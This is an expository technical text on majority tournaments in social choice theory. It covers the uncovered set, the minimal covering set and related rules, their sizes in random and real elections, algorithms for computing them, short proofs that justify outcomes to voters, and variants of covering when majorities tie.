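For UC, the proof follows from the two-step rule. Suppose x beats y. Then x covers y unless y beats some third alternative z that beats x. A given z does this with probability 1/4, so it fails to with probability 3/4. There are n − 2 possible choices of z, so x covers y with probability (3/4)ⁿ⁻². Since there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, the expected number of pairs in which one alternative covers the other is

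n(n − 1)/2 × (3/4)ⁿ⁻².

The first factor grows much more slowly than the second shrinks, so the expected number falls toward zero. The probability that any such pair exists is at most the expected number, so it falls toward zero too.

We can also calculate the average size of UC exactly. If x beats d alternatives, then each of the n − 1 − d alternatives that beat x must lose to at least one of those d. Each does so with probability 1 − 1/2ᵈ, so x is uncovered with probability (1 − 1/2ᵈ)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ᵈ. Averaging this over the possible values of d and multiplying by n gives the last column:

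| Alternatives | Expected number of covered pairs | Average size of UC |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 7.2 |
| 20 | 1.1 | 19.1 |
| 30 | 0.14 | 29.9 |
| 50 | 0.001 | 49.999 |

So UC still removes more than a quarter of the alternatives when there are ten, but almost none when there are twenty or more. This surprised the mathematician Stephen Maurer, who studied pecking orders among chickens and called the uncovered ones kings. *Generalized Kings and Single-Elimination Winners in Random Tournaments* (Manurangsi and Suksompong, 2021) quotes his account of a student's program that generated 100 random flocks of 16 chickens. Every flock had at least eight kings, and most had 14 or more. This is consistent with the formula, which gives an average of about 2.1 covered pairs for 16 alternatives, and therefore at least 13.9 kings on average.

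The Banks set needs a longer argument, because x must head a transitive set whose members don't all lose to the same alternative. In a large random tournament, x beats about half the alternatives, and Fey shows that these contain many separate transitive sets of roughly log₂ n members. Each set has a reasonable chance of meeting the condition, and that chance does not shrink as n grows. Because the number of sets grows with n, at least one of them almost certainly meets it when n is large.

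### Why the minimal covering set fills up too

MC is smaller than UC in some tournaments, so Fey's theorem doesn't determine the size of MC. Fey conjectured that MC also contains every alternative in almost all large tournaments, and Scott and Fey (2010) proved this in *The Minimal Covering Set in Large Tournaments*. Their proof uses *dominating sets*. A subset R dominates a tournament if every alternative outside R loses to at least one member of R.

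1. Large random tournaments almost never have small dominating sets. Any small group is likely to lose entirely to some outsider, so a dominating set almost always needs more than ½ log₂ n members.
2. If B is a covering set and R is a part of B that dominates B, then R dominates the whole tournament. Otherwise some outsider x would beat every member of R. It would reach the rest of B through R, so no member of B would cover it.
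3. Each member y of B must therefore lose to many other members. If only m members beat y, we can dominate B with y and a dominating set of those m alternatives, which needs at most log₂(m + 1) members. By the first two steps this total must exceed ½ log₂ n, so m must be greater than √n/2 − 1.
4. For y to cover an outsider, the outsider must lose to all of the members that beat y. With 10,000 alternatives there are at least 50 of them, so the probability is less than one in a quadrillion for any given y and outsider.

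For B to be a covering set, some member of B must cover each alternative outside it. Scott and Fey added up the probabilities that this happens for every possible set B smaller than the whole tournament, and showed that the total approaches zero as the number of alternatives grows. Their estimates become useful only with thousands of alternatives, so we can't use the theorem to determine how large MC is for a committee with ten options.

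With five alternatives, MC is smaller than UC in about 12% of tournaments, all of them labelings of T5. Seedig found that MC first differs from the bipartisan set (BP) with six alternatives, so with five, both have an average size of 2.5. The average size of UC is higher by 120/1,024, which matches the 120 labelings of T5 among the 1,024 tournaments on five labeled alternatives.

BP contains half of the alternatives on average, even when there are many. Scott and Fey report a formula by Fisher and Reeves which implies that every set with an odd number of members is equally likely to be BP. With ten alternatives, BP has between three and seven members about 96% of the time.

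Keeping every alternative isn't clearly a mistake in a random tournament, since coin tosses give no lasting reason to prefer one alternative to another. The Copeland set almost never contains every alternative when the tournament is large, but Fey warns against counting this in its favor. The gap between the highest number of victories and the next highest is almost always tiny compared with the number of alternatives, so a small Copeland set may reflect luck.

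### When some alternatives are favorites

In most real contests, some alternatives are stronger than others. *Robust Bounds on Choosing from Large Tournaments* therefore gives each pair its own win probability, anywhere between p and 1 − p, but still requires the results to be independent. As the number of alternatives n grows, the probability that UC contains all of them approaches 1 if p is at least c√(ln n / n), where c is any constant above √2.

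The proof is the same as before, except that a given z now provides a two-step route with probability at least p² instead of 1/4. The probability that one alternative has no route to another is then at most about 1/n^(c²). There are fewer than n² ordered pairs, so the expected number of pairs without a route approaches zero when c² is greater than 2.

This threshold is the right one up to a constant. Suppose the alternatives have a ranking by strength, and the weaker of any two wins with probability at most 0.6√(log n / n). Then UC almost surely drops something. The weakest alternative has so few victories that one of the strongest probably beats it and everything it beats. The two formulas give these values for p:

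| Alternatives | UC keeps everything above about | UC drops something below about |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 12% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 4% | 2% |

The theorems concern the limit as n grows, but simulations with 50 to 1,000 alternatives agreed with them. At the higher value, UC contained every alternative in almost every tournament, while at the lower value it almost always excluded at least one.

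The uncovered set may still be large even when it excludes some alternatives. Manurangsi and Suksompong proved that most alternatives remain uncovered until p, the probability that a weaker alternative beats a stronger one, falls to around log n / n, or about 0.7% for 1,000 alternatives. An alternative in the middle of the ranking beats about n/2 others, and about pn/2 of these beat any given stronger rival. The weakest alternative beats only about pn others, and about p²n of these beat a given strong rival. As p falls, the weakest alternatives therefore lose their two-step routes to stronger rivals long before the middle ones do.

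Even a wide range of strengths doesn't keep UC small if the results are independent. In another simulation from *Robust Bounds*, the favorite's chance of winning rose steadily with the gap in rank, from about even for neighbors to certainty when the strongest met the weakest. UC still came to contain every alternative as their number grew. A random third alternative loses to the weakest and beats the strongest with probability about 1/24, so with 200 alternatives the weakest has about eight two-step routes to the strongest on average.

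### Simulated elections and real data

Seedig tested the rules on elections instead of independent pairwise results. He simulated 51 voters choosing among 5 to 30 alternatives, with 100 runs for each setting, and computed the majority tournament each time. He generated voters' preferences in several ways:

- **Impartial culture:** each voter's ranking is equally likely to be any of the possible ones.
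- **Urn models:** after each voter draws a ranking, extra copies of it go back into the urn, so later voters are more likely to share it.
- **Mallows models:** voters' rankings are noisy copies of one shared ranking, or of one of four.
- **Spatial model:** as before, but with voters and alternatives placed at random in a square.
- **Condorcet noise:** each voter judges each pair correctly with probability 55%, so a single voter's preferences can be cyclic.

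With at least ten alternatives, every rule he tested except the top cycle eliminated at least 75% of them on average, under every model in which voters have consistent rankings. With 30 alternatives, UC, MC and BP therefore kept at most seven or eight on average. In the coin-toss tournaments he included for comparison, UC kept an average of 29.9 of 30 alternatives and BP kept 15.

The top cycle was the largest set on average, followed by UC and the Banks set. MC, the iterated uncovered set and the tournament equilibrium set were smaller and similar in size, and BP was smaller still. Seedig judged the differences too small to justify choosing one rule over another, and recommended deciding by axioms instead. The averages also combine many elections that have a Condorcet winner, where all these rules choose one alternative, with others where they choose several, so an average of three doesn't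 mean that a typical election leaves three alternatives.

Real data gave even smaller sets. Seedig examined the 354 majority tournaments then in PrefLib, a public library of preference data. All but nine had a Condorcet winner. In those nine, UC never had more than four members, even though one of the tournaments had 242 alternatives.

MC can therefore be smaller than UC in at most nine of the 354 tournaments, or 2.5%. We can say exactly when this happens. Without a Condorcet winner, both sets have at least three members, so they are equal if UC has three. If UC has four, MC has exactly three, because no tournament on four alternatives leaves all of them uncovered:

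- If one of the four loses to all the others, they cover it.
- If one beats all the others, it covers them.
- Otherwise two alternatives have two victories each and two have one. Of the two with one victory, let u be the one that beats the other, v. Then u reaches only v and the single alternative that v beats, so it can't reach the fourth.

In these data, switching from UC to MC would rarely have changed the shortlist, and then only by one alternative. MC's better axiomatic properties matter more in cases that are rare in PrefLib, such as when someone adds proposals to create a cycle.

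### Why the theorems and the data disagree

Majority voting amplifies small advantages. Suppose each of 51 voters independently prefers the better of two alternatives with probability 65%. The majority then picks the worse one only about 1% of the time, or about 24% of the time if the probability is 55%. When voters mostly agree, one alternative often beats all the others. If coin tosses decided each pairwise contest instead, the probability of such a Condorcet winner would be n/2ⁿ⁻¹ for n alternatives, or about 2% for ten.

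But agreement can't be the whole explanation, because the sets were also small under impartial culture, where voters have no tendency to agree. The pairwise results are also linked because each voter ranks all the alternatives consistently. If y beats z and z beats x, many voters rank y above z and many rank z above x, so y is more likely to beat x as well. With three voters who rank x, y and z at random, only 12 of the 216 possible elections produce a cycle, or about 6%. The figure is about 9% with many voters, and 25% if coin tosses decide each pairwise result. When one alternative beats another, the loser can reach the winner in two steps only through such a cycle, so fewer cycles mean more covering.

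The gap might close for very large numbers of alternatives. Fey conjectured that his results also hold when each voter's ranking is random, and noted that Bell had already proved this for the top cycle. Seedig's simulations stopped at 30 alternatives, so they don't contradict the conjecture. For shortlists of the size committees normally consider, the simulations are the better guide.

In the spatial model, there is almost never a Condorcet winner when every point on the plane is available. But Seedig found that when the alternatives are a limited number of random points, the majority relation is more orderly than in the other models. A central alternative can beat 29 others even though it would lose to some point that nobody proposed. Data from fixed lists of options may therefore understate how often cycles arise in a legislature, where members can write new amendments.

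### Choosing within the set

When several alternatives remain, a group may want to know which are the most secure. Suksompong's *Tournaments in Computational Social Choice* describes one measure, the *margin of victory*, which Brill and colleagues proposed in 2020. For a chosen alternative, it is the smallest number of pairwise results that someone would have to reverse to remove that alternative from the chosen set. If one alternative covers another, the first has a margin of victory under UC at least as large as the second's.

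In T5, reversing e's victory over a removes d from UC, as in the earlier example of a false ballot. One reversal can also remove a or b. For example, if c beat b, c would cover a, and if d beat c, d would cover b. Removing c takes two reversals, such as making b beat both a and d. So c has a margin of two, while a, b and d each have a margin of one.

A group could use this to choose c alone, but its rule would then fail the strong superset property, as the Copeland and Slater sets do.

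## How are the two sets computed, and how can a result be justified to voters?

The uncovered set (UC) is easy to compute, and its results are easy to justify to voters. The minimal covering set (MC) takes more work to compute, and researchers know less about how to prove its results briefly.

### Squaring the table of results

The simplest way to find UC is to check, for every pair of alternatives, whether one covers the other. With n alternatives this takes about n³ steps, because each check goes through all the others. For 1,000 alternatives that is about a billion steps, which a computer can do in seconds.

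The two-step rule leads to a faster method. It uses a table M of the results, with a 1 where the row's alternative beats the column's and a 0 everywhere else. The entry of M² in row x and column y is the sum, over every alternative z, of the entry for x against z times the entry for z against y. Each product is 1 only if x beats z and z beats y, so the sum counts the two-step routes from x to y.

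Now add M, which records direct victories, and a 1 in each diagonal cell, where an alternative meets itself. An alternative is in UC exactly when its row has no zeros. For T5, the final table is:

| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| b | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| c | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| d | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| e | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The 2 in row b and column a means that b can reach a through either c or e. The only zero is in row e and column c, so UC leaves out only e.

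The ordinary way to multiply two such tables also takes about n³ steps, so squaring saves time only because faster methods exist. Volker Strassen found the first in 1969, and it takes about n^2.81 steps. The smallest power of n that any method can approach is called the exponent of matrix multiplication. Brandt and colleagues wrote that finding UC this way takes n^2.38 steps, and by 2024 the best known power was about 2.371. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, reports on the November 2026 proof by the AI company OpenAI that the exponent is exactly 9/4. Brandt had earlier mentioned the common belief that it was 2, in *Tournament Solutions and their Applications to Multiagent Decision-Making*.

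UC therefore takes at most about n^2.25 steps to compute. This bound matters more for theory than for elections. In *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, Pass (2026) gives an explicit method for tables of whole numbers, the case needed here, but notes that its hidden constants are enormous.

The 9/4 limit also applies only to multiplying tables, so another method of finding UC might be faster, though it would still need about n² steps. Arora and Kumar (2026) report in *Quantum Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions* that any non-quantum algorithm for UC must, in the worst case, look at a fixed fraction of all the results. One unread result can change the answer. In T5, for example, d is in UC only because e beats a.

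If each comparison requires a separate poll, a group can save effort by first looking for a Condorcet winner. With 30 alternatives, this takes at most 54 of the 435 possible comparisons. If there is a Condorcet winner, UC and MC each contain only that alternative, and the group can stop.

### Why the minimal covering set is harder

Checking whether a given set is a covering set is easy, because we only have to test each outsider against it. Finding the smallest covering set is harder. With 30 alternatives there are more than a billion sets to test, and with 100 there are about 10³⁰. Dutta looked for an efficient method and didn't find one. Laslier wrote in 1997 that finding MC by hand was almost impossible with ten or more alternatives.

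Brandt explains why two obvious shortcuts fail. The first is to start with all the alternatives and remove them one at a time, as long as the rest still form a covering set. This method cannot remove anything from T6, the earlier example with three originals and three copies, even though MC contains only three of the six alternatives. No alternative in T6 covers another, so the five left after any removal do not form a covering set.

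The second shortcut, starting with one alternative and adding outsiders that pass the test, can add alternatives that don't belong in MC. In T5, c and e both pass the test against {a} because both beat a, but only c is in MC.

### The algorithm of Brandt and Fischer

Brandt and Fischer solved the problem in 2008 by starting from the bipartisan set (BP), the alternatives that the equilibrium lottery uses. Every covering set contains BP, so it is a safe place to begin. The algorithm has four steps:

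1. Compute BP for the whole tournament and call it B.
2. Test each outsider against B alone. Let C be the set of outsiders that no member of B covers.
3. If C is empty, stop. B is the minimal covering set.
4. Otherwise, compute BP for the tournament among the members of C, add it to B, and return to step 2.

Steps 1 and 4 use *linear programming*, a standard method for finding numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Here the numbers are the probabilities in the lottery. They can't be negative, they must add up to 1, and no alternative may have a positive score against them. In T5, the conditions for c, b and a are:

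- p(b) ≥ p(a) + p(d) + p(e)
- p(a) + p(d) ≥ p(c) + p(e)
- p(c) + p(e) ≥ p(b) + p(d)

These three conditions are enough to find the probabilities by hand. Combining them gives p(b) ≥ p(b) + p(d) + p(e), so d and e have probability zero. The conditions then reduce to p(b) ≥ p(a) ≥ p(c) ≥ p(b), so a, b and c have probability 1/3 each. Since {a, b, c} covers both d and e, the algorithm stops at the first test.

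BP isn't enough, for example, when two outsiders, p and q, join the earlier circle of five, v₁ to v₅, in which each beats the next two. Both outsiders beat only v₁ and v₃ in the circle, and p beats q. Each does as badly against the circle as the single outsider did before, so BP is still the circle.

| Round | B | Outsiders that pass the test | Added to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | v₁ to v₅ | p and q | p |
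| 2 | v₁ to v₅, and p | none | nothing |

In the first round, no member of the circle beats both v₁ and v₃, so neither outsider, p or q, is covered. BP of {p, q} is p alone, so only p joins B. Then p covers q, because it beats q, v₁ and v₃. MC therefore has six members. Adding both outsiders in the first round would have wrongly included q.

A program could also treat the pair {p, q} as one alternative, find MC for the remaining six, and then choose between p and q, because the pair is a component and MC is composition-consistent. Brandt and colleagues note that finding the components takes little time and often speeds up the rest of the computation.

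### Why the algorithm never adds too much

B starts inside MC. We need to show that if B is inside MC at the start of a round, everything added in that round is in MC too.

Let K be the members of C that belong to MC. We first show that K is a covering set of the tournament among the members of C. Take any x in C that isn't in MC. Some y in MC covers x when x joins MC. There are three places y could be:

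- **In B.** Then y would cover x when x joins B. But x passed the test against B, so this is impossible.
- **In MC, but in neither B nor C.** Then y failed the test, so some z in B covers y when y joins B. By the same argument as for repeated elimination, z also covers x when x joins B, which is again impossible.
- **In K.** This is the only remaining possibility.

So K contains an alternative that covers x in K ∪ {x}, which makes K a covering set of C. Every covering set of C contains the bipartisan set of C, so everything the algorithm adds is in K, and therefore in MC.

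When no outsider passes the test, B is a covering set. MC lies inside every covering set, and B lies inside MC, so B equals MC. Each round adds at least one alternative, so there are at most n rounds. Each round takes *polynomial time* (the number of steps is at most some fixed power of n), so the whole algorithm does too.

The proof shows that adding the whole minimal covering set of C in step 4 would also be safe. But the program would then have to run itself on C, and again on smaller sets within it, which Brandt and Fischer warn can take exponential time. Adding BP avoids this recursion because linear programming finds BP directly.

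Knowing some members of a set doesn't usually make it easy to find the rest. A fast algorithm can find one member of the Banks set, for example, but finding all of them is NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast method and most experts believe none exists.

### Short proofs for the uncovered set

Publishing every pairwise result would let voters recompute the outcome, but few would do so. In *Explaining Tournament Solutions with Minimal Supports*, Contet, Grandi and Mengin (2025) use a shorter justification called a *minimal support*. This is a set of pairwise results that guarantees an alternative is chosen whatever the other results are, and that loses this guarantee if any result is removed.

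In T5, four of the ten results are enough to prove that d belongs to UC:

- d beats b, and b beats c.
- d beats e, and e beats a.

A voter can see from this list that d reaches every other alternative in at most two steps. If the list gave no such route to some alternative, that alternative could still beat d and everything d beats, depending on the results missing from the list.

Every minimal support for a member of UC has exactly n − 1 results. It must list one defeat of each other alternative, the last step of the route from the member to that alternative, and it needs no others. The proof is therefore much shorter than the computation, which may have to examine about n² results. Because the size is the same for every member of UC, a group can't use it to choose among them, as it can with the margin of victory.

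People who supported a losing option may want an explanation even more. *Characterizing Necessary Losers to Explain Tournaments Solutions* (Contet, Grandi and Mengin, 2026) studies the shortest proof that a rule rejects an alternative. For UC this also takes exactly n − 1 results. To prove that UC rejects e from T5, we can show that c beats e and that each remaining alternative either loses to c or beats e. Here c beats a, while b and d beat e. Leaving open which alternative covers e never makes a UC proof shorter.

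Other rules can need much longer proofs. With 30 alternatives and 435 results, the shortest proofs have these sizes:

| Rule | Proof that it chooses an alternative | Proof that it rejects one |
|---|---|---|
| Uncovered set | 29 | 29 |
| Top cycle | 29 | 29 to 225 |
| Copeland set | 29 to 406 | 15 to 30 |

A Copeland winner may need almost the whole tournament, because the proof must show that nobody else has more victories.

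These proofs show that a group applied its rule correctly, not that the rule is good. Contet and colleagues cite experiments in which explaining an election's outcome made voters more willing to accept it, especially if they disliked it. They haven't yet tested their own explanations on voters.

### When the size of each majority counts

The *weighted uncovered set* uses the number of voters on each side of a pairwise comparison. One alternative covers another if it doesn't lose to the other and gets at least as many votes as the other does against every third alternative. A proof for this set lists individual voters' preferences between pairs of alternatives, and its size is the number of preferences listed.

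Contet and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a chosen alternative has a support of at most a given size, so there is probably no fast way to find the smallest support. With v voters, w reaches y through z if the votes for w over z and the votes for z over y add up to at least v + 1. The same votes for w over z can be used to reach several alternatives, so finding the smallest support means choosing a few intermediate alternatives that together reach all the others. Their proof uses the similar set cover problem, which asks for the fewest sets that together contain every item on a list. In the unweighted case there is nothing to optimize, because each alternative always adds one result to the support.

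With v voters and n alternatives, the shortest support has between v + n − 2 and (v + 1)(n − 1) preferences. The election that produces T5 has three voters and five alternatives, so its shortest support has between 6 and 16 of the 30 preferences.

Proving a rejection is easier. The shortest proof involves only one or two covering alternatives, so a program can find it in polynomial time by trying every pair. With three voters and five alternatives, this proof needs at most 11 preferences.

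### Short proofs for the minimal covering set

Neither paper discusses MC, and nobody seems to have found a formula for the size of its smallest supports. But some proofs follow from what we already know.

Brandt and Fischer point out that an alternative is outside MC exactly when some covering set omits it. We can therefore prove that MC excludes d in T5 by presenting {a, b, c} and listing the six results that make it a covering set: a beats b and d, b beats e, and c beats a, d and e. These results are enough to exclude both d and e, whatever the other four results are. The explanation for d is longer than the explanation for why UC excludes e because it has to justify the whole set {a, b, c}.

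It is harder to prove that MC chooses an alternative, because we must show that every covering set contains it. For members of BP, the equilibrium lottery is a convenient proof, since anyone can check that no alternative has a positive score against it. For other members of MC, such as p in the earlier example, a group could publish each round of the algorithm, but voters would also have to understand why the algorithm works.

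The proof is short whenever MC is a three-way cycle. We list the three results in the cycle and, for each outsider, two losses to members of the cycle. One of the two members that beat the outsider also beats the third member, so it covers the outsider regardless of the result between the outsider and the third member. The cycle is therefore a covering set. Every alternative has at least one listed loss, so there is no Condorcet winner. MC therefore has at least three members and must be the whole cycle.

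This proof takes 2n − 3 pairwise results, or seven for T5, and justifies the entire shortlist at once. MC was a three-way cycle in all nine PrefLib tournaments without a Condorcet winner. For the tournament with 242 alternatives, 481 of the 29,161 results are enough.

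## What changes when majorities can tie?

With an even number of voters, a pairwise vote can end in a tie. If each voter is equally likely to prefer either of two alternatives, the alternatives tie about 25% of the time with ten voters and about 8% of the time with 100. McGarvey's construction uses two voters for each pair of alternatives, and leaving those two out makes the pair tie, so any pattern of victories and ties can occur.

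Definitions of covering that are equivalent in tournaments stop being equivalent when majorities can tie. We can construct a four-voter example by adding a second voter with the ranking xyz to Condorcet's three voters, whose rankings are xyz, yzx and zxy. Here x beats y and y beats z, each by three votes to one, but x and z tie. Nothing beats x, but x isn't a Condorcet winner because it doesn't beat z.

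### Upward, downward and two-sided covering

Suppose that p beats q. There are three common ways to say that p covers q:

- **Upward covering** requires everything that beats p to beat q too. Donald Gillies used it in 1959 in his work on cooperative games.
- **Downward covering** requires p to beat everything that q beats. Georges Bordes introduced this version in 1983.
- **Two-sided covering** requires both. Richard McKelvey developed this version in 1986.

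In the four-voter example, x upward covers y, because nothing beats x. But x doesn't downward cover y, because y beats z and x only ties with z. y downward covers z, because z beats nothing. But y doesn't upward cover z, because x beats y and only ties with z. So the upward uncovered set is {x, z}, the downward uncovered set is {x, y}, and the two-sided one contains all three alternatives.

The upward and downward uncovered sets can have no members in common. Suppose that u beats v, v beats w and w beats u. For each of these pairs, add a new alternative that loses to the winner and beats the loser, and let all other pairs tie. Let x be the new alternative for u and v. Then x upward covers v, because only u beats x and u also beats v. But u downward covers x, because x beats only v, which u also beats. By symmetry, the upward uncovered set consists of the three new alternatives, and the downward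 one consists of u, v and w.

*Uncovered Sets* (Duggan 2011) added two extreme versions of covering. Under *deep covering*, p covers q if p beats q and everything that beats or ties with p beats q. Under *shallow covering*, p covers q if p beats or ties with q and everything that beats p beats or ties with q. The deep uncovered set contains the uncovered sets from all the other versions, and the shallow uncovered set lies inside all of them. The shallow uncovered set can be empty, because if there are only two alternatives and they tie, they cover each other.

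Each version has its own two-step rule. An alternative p is uncovered if it reaches every other alternative q in one of these ways:

| Version | Direct route | Two-step route through some z | Uncovered in the four-voter example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | p beats q | both steps are victories | x |
| Upward | p beats or ties with q | the second step is a victory, the first may be a tie | x, z |
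| Downward | p beats or ties with q | the first step is a victory, the second may be a tie | x, y |
| Two-sided | p beats or ties with q | at least one step is a victory | x, y, z |
| Deep | p beats or ties with q | both steps may be ties | x, y, z |

The differences matter most for finite lists of options. In a spatial model, the policies that tie with a given policy usually form only a thin boundary. Duggan gives conditions under which the upward, downward and two-sided versions coincide.

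### Which version should a group use?

Peris and Subiza (1999), in *Condorcet choice correspondences for weak tournaments*, defend the two-sided version. They argue that an alternative should cover another only if it does at least as well against every rival. In the four-voter example, x upward covers y but does worse than y against z, and y downward covers z but does worse than z against x.

Their axioms lead to the same version. With ties, Moulin's axioms no longer settle every choice from two or three alternatives, so Peris and Subiza add the weak superset property and two new conditions:

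1. If a rule chooses exactly two alternatives, they must tie.
2. Suppose that one alternative beats a second, the second beats a third, and the first beats or ties with the third. If the rule chooses the third, it must choose the second, and if it chooses the second, it must choose the first. (The full condition applies to groups of tied alternatives.)

In the four-voter example, the first condition rules out {x, y}, because x beats y. The second rules out {x, z} and every set without x. The weak superset property rules out {x}, because removing the unchosen y would leave x and z tied, and a neutral rule would then have to choose both. Only {x, y, z} is left. The two-sided uncovered set is the finest rule that satisfies all these axioms.

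The second condition is open to doubt. It requires a group that chooses z to choose y as well, although y loses to x and z loses only to y. A group that dislikes this can use the upward version, which Brandt and Dong characterize separately. Among rules based only on majority comparisons, the upward version is the finest that satisfies a weak form of idempotence and chooses by a transitive strict preference of the kind described earlier. That preference may depend on which alternatives are available.

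Ties also weaken the argument from party competition. In a tournament, one platform covers another exactly when it weakly dominates it. In the four-voter example, x weakly dominates z, because x and z tie, x beats y, and z loses to y. But x doesn't cover z under any of the first three definitions, because x doesn't beat z.

Dutta and Laslier show that replacing covering with weak dominance can leave no set that is both internally and externally stable. This happens in the four-voter example. The set {x, y, z} fails because x dominates z, and {x, y} fails because x dominates y when only those two are available. But {x} can't exclude z, which ties with x, and {x, z} can't exclude y, which beats z.

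### Smallest covering sets

For two-sided covering, there is still exactly one minimal covering set (MC). Peris and Subiza proved this, and Dutta and Laslier extended it to comparisons that also record the size of each majority. MC keeps monotonicity, stability and the strong superset property.

The proof that uses a chain between two covering sets needs both halves of the definition of covering. Each alternative in the chain covers the one before it, and the proof must show that each beats all the earlier ones. It uses the downward half of covering to compare alternatives from the same covering set and the upward half to compare alternatives from different sets.

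With only the upward half of the covering condition, the chain can cycle forever. Suppose a beats b, b beats c, c beats d, and d beats a, while the opposite pairs tie. Then {a, c} is an upward covering set, because a covers b when only b is added to the set, and c covers d when only d is added. {b, d} is also an upward covering set for the same reason. The two sets are disjoint, and neither contains a smaller upward covering set. The chain from b goes to a, then d, then c, and back to b.

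Under two-sided covering, the minimal covering set is unique. Moving every alternative one place around the circle leaves the majority results unchanged, so this set must contain all four.

Upward covering at least guarantees that a minimal covering set exists. Brandt and Fischer proved this by showing that repeatedly eliminating upward covered alternatives always ends in a covering set. They also studied the stable sets of von Neumann and Morgenstern, in which no member beats another and every outsider loses to some member. With ties, a stable set can have several members, and every stable set is a minimal upward covering set, as {a, c} and {b, d} are in the circle.

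Downward covering is worse, because there may be no covering set at all. In the four-voter example:

- {x} fails because z ties with x and so remains uncovered.
- {x, y} and {x, y, z} fail internal stability, because x covers y in the first and y covers z in the second.
- {x, z} fails because x doesn't cover y when y is added.
- Any set without x fails because nothing beats x.

Brandt and Fischer note that requiring only external stability would restore existence. In a tournament, this does not change the smallest set, but here it changes the definition. The set {x, y} would qualify, although x covers y in it.

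Even when downward covering sets exist, more than one may be minimal. For example, if six alternatives are arranged in a circle so that each beats the next two and ties with the one opposite, the two sets made up of every second alternative are both minimal downward covering sets.

With ties, the tournament game can also have many equilibria, so the bipartisan set (BP) is no longer well defined. Dutta and Laslier replace it with the *essential set*, which contains every alternative that has positive probability in at least one equilibrium. In the four-voter example, the equilibria are the lotteries that give x a probability of at least 1/2 and z the rest, so the essential set is {x, z}.

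The essential set lies inside the two-sided MC, as BP does in a tournament, but it need not overlap with the one-sided uncovered sets. Duggan gives a ten-alternative example in which the essential set and the upward uncovered set share no members, and a similar example for the downward uncovered set.

### Why one-sided covering sets are hard to find

Brandt and Fischer's polynomial-time algorithm for MC also works with ties if it starts from the essential set and uses two-sided covering. For one-sided covering, they proved that deciding whether an alternative belongs to some minimal covering set is NP-hard.

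Their proof for upward covering translates a logic puzzle into a pattern of victories and ties. The puzzle has a list of clauses, such as "A is true or B is false", and asks whether one choice of true or false for each variable can satisfy them all. This is the standard example of an NP-complete problem. The translation works as follows:

1. Each variable becomes a circle of four alternatives like the one above. One of its two minimal covering sets stands for "true" and the other for "false".
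2. Each clause becomes an alternative. For every variable setting that would satisfy the clause, one alternative in the corresponding set beats it.
3. A final alternative, d, loses to every clause alternative.

If the chosen settings satisfy a clause, a member of the covering set beats and covers the clause alternative, so the set excludes it. If they don't, no chosen alternative from the circles beats the clause alternative, so the set includes it, and it covers d. Therefore d belongs to some minimal upward covering set exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

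Baumeister, Fischer and colleagues (2009) proved in *The Complexity of Computing Minimal Unidirectional Covering Sets* that no polynomial-time algorithm can find a minimal upward or downward covering set unless P = NP, which most experts doubt. For downward covering, this holds even when such a set is known to exist. Checking whether a proposed set is minimal is also hard.

### Breaking the ties in every possible way

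Another approach avoids choosing a definition of covering. *Extending Tournament Solutions*, by Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein, uses the fact that breaking every tie turns the results into a tournament. The *conservative extension* of a tournament solution chooses every alternative that the solution chooses for at least one way of breaking the ties. In the four-voter example, breaking the tie in favor of x makes x a Condorcet winner, and breaking it in favor of z gives a three-way cycle. The conservative extension of any Condorcet-consistent solution therefore chooses all three alternatives.

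The extension keeps most of the axioms that the original solution satisfies, including monotonicity, stability and composition-consistency. To prove this for the strong superset property, suppose we remove some alternatives that the extension doesn't choose. The original solution doesn't choose them however we break the ties, so its choice stays the same. Every way of breaking the remaining ties comes from some way of breaking all of them, so the combined choice also stays the same. Regularity carries over only when the number of alternatives is odd.

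Applied to the uncovered set (UC), the extension gives the deep uncovered set, which contains every alternative that is uncovered under some way of breaking the ties. To test an alternative p, we first break all of p's own ties in its favor. We then break every tie between an alternative that p now beats and one that beats p in favor of the first. These choices never conflict, and no other way of breaking the ties lets p reach more alternatives in one or two steps. One test per alternative is therefore enough, even though 20 ties can be broken in more than a million ways.

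Other solutions may not have such a shortcut. The work on possible equilibrium actions mentioned earlier proved that the same task is NP-hard for BP. Brandt and colleagues left the question open for MC in 2014.

They also found that the conservative extension of MC is sometimes strictly smaller than the two-sided MC and sometimes strictly larger. When it is larger, it can include an alternative that every voter ranks below another, which is a serious drawback. Suppose two voters have the rankings xyz and zxy. Both prefer x to y, and the other two pairs tie. If y wins its tie with z, and z wins its tie with x, the result is a three-way cycle, from which every tournament solution chooses all three alternatives. So every conservative extension chooses y, although both voters prefer x.

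As in a tournament, the two-sided uncovered set never contains an alternative that every voter ranks below some other one, because the higher-ranked alternative gets at least as many votes against any third alternative as the lower-ranked one does. In the example, the two-sided UC and MC are both {x, z}.

The better approach depends on what a tie means. If it stands for a vote that hasn't happened yet or that a chair will decide later, the conservative extension contains exactly the alternatives that could still be chosen. If the tie is the group's final decision, the extension may keep an option that everyone wants to reject, and the two-sided sets are easier to defend.

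### Similar candidates

Candidates are clones if every voter ranks them next to each other. A rule is *independent of clones* if adding a clone, or removing one while others remain, never changes whether any of the clones wins or which other candidates win. This is weaker than composition-consistency, which also determines which of the clones win. In tournaments, UC satisfies both.

*Split Cycle* (Holliday and Pacuit 2020) showed that Fishburn's original definition of UC fails the weaker condition when there are ties. Under this definition, p excludes q if everything that beats p also beats q, and something that doesn't beat p beats q. Unlike the versions above, it doesn't require p to beat q.

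Suppose a party's candidate ties with an independent, d, in a two-candidate election. Fishburn's rule chooses both. Now suppose the party runs three candidates, p₁, p₂ and p₃. Six voters rank them next to each other, two in each of the orders p₁p₂p₃, p₂p₃p₁ and p₃p₁p₂. In each pair of voters, one puts d first and the other puts d last. The three candidates then form a cycle, with majorities of four to two, and d ties with all of them. Since nothing beats d and each party candidate loses to another, d excludes all three, so the party loses its place only because it ran more candidates.

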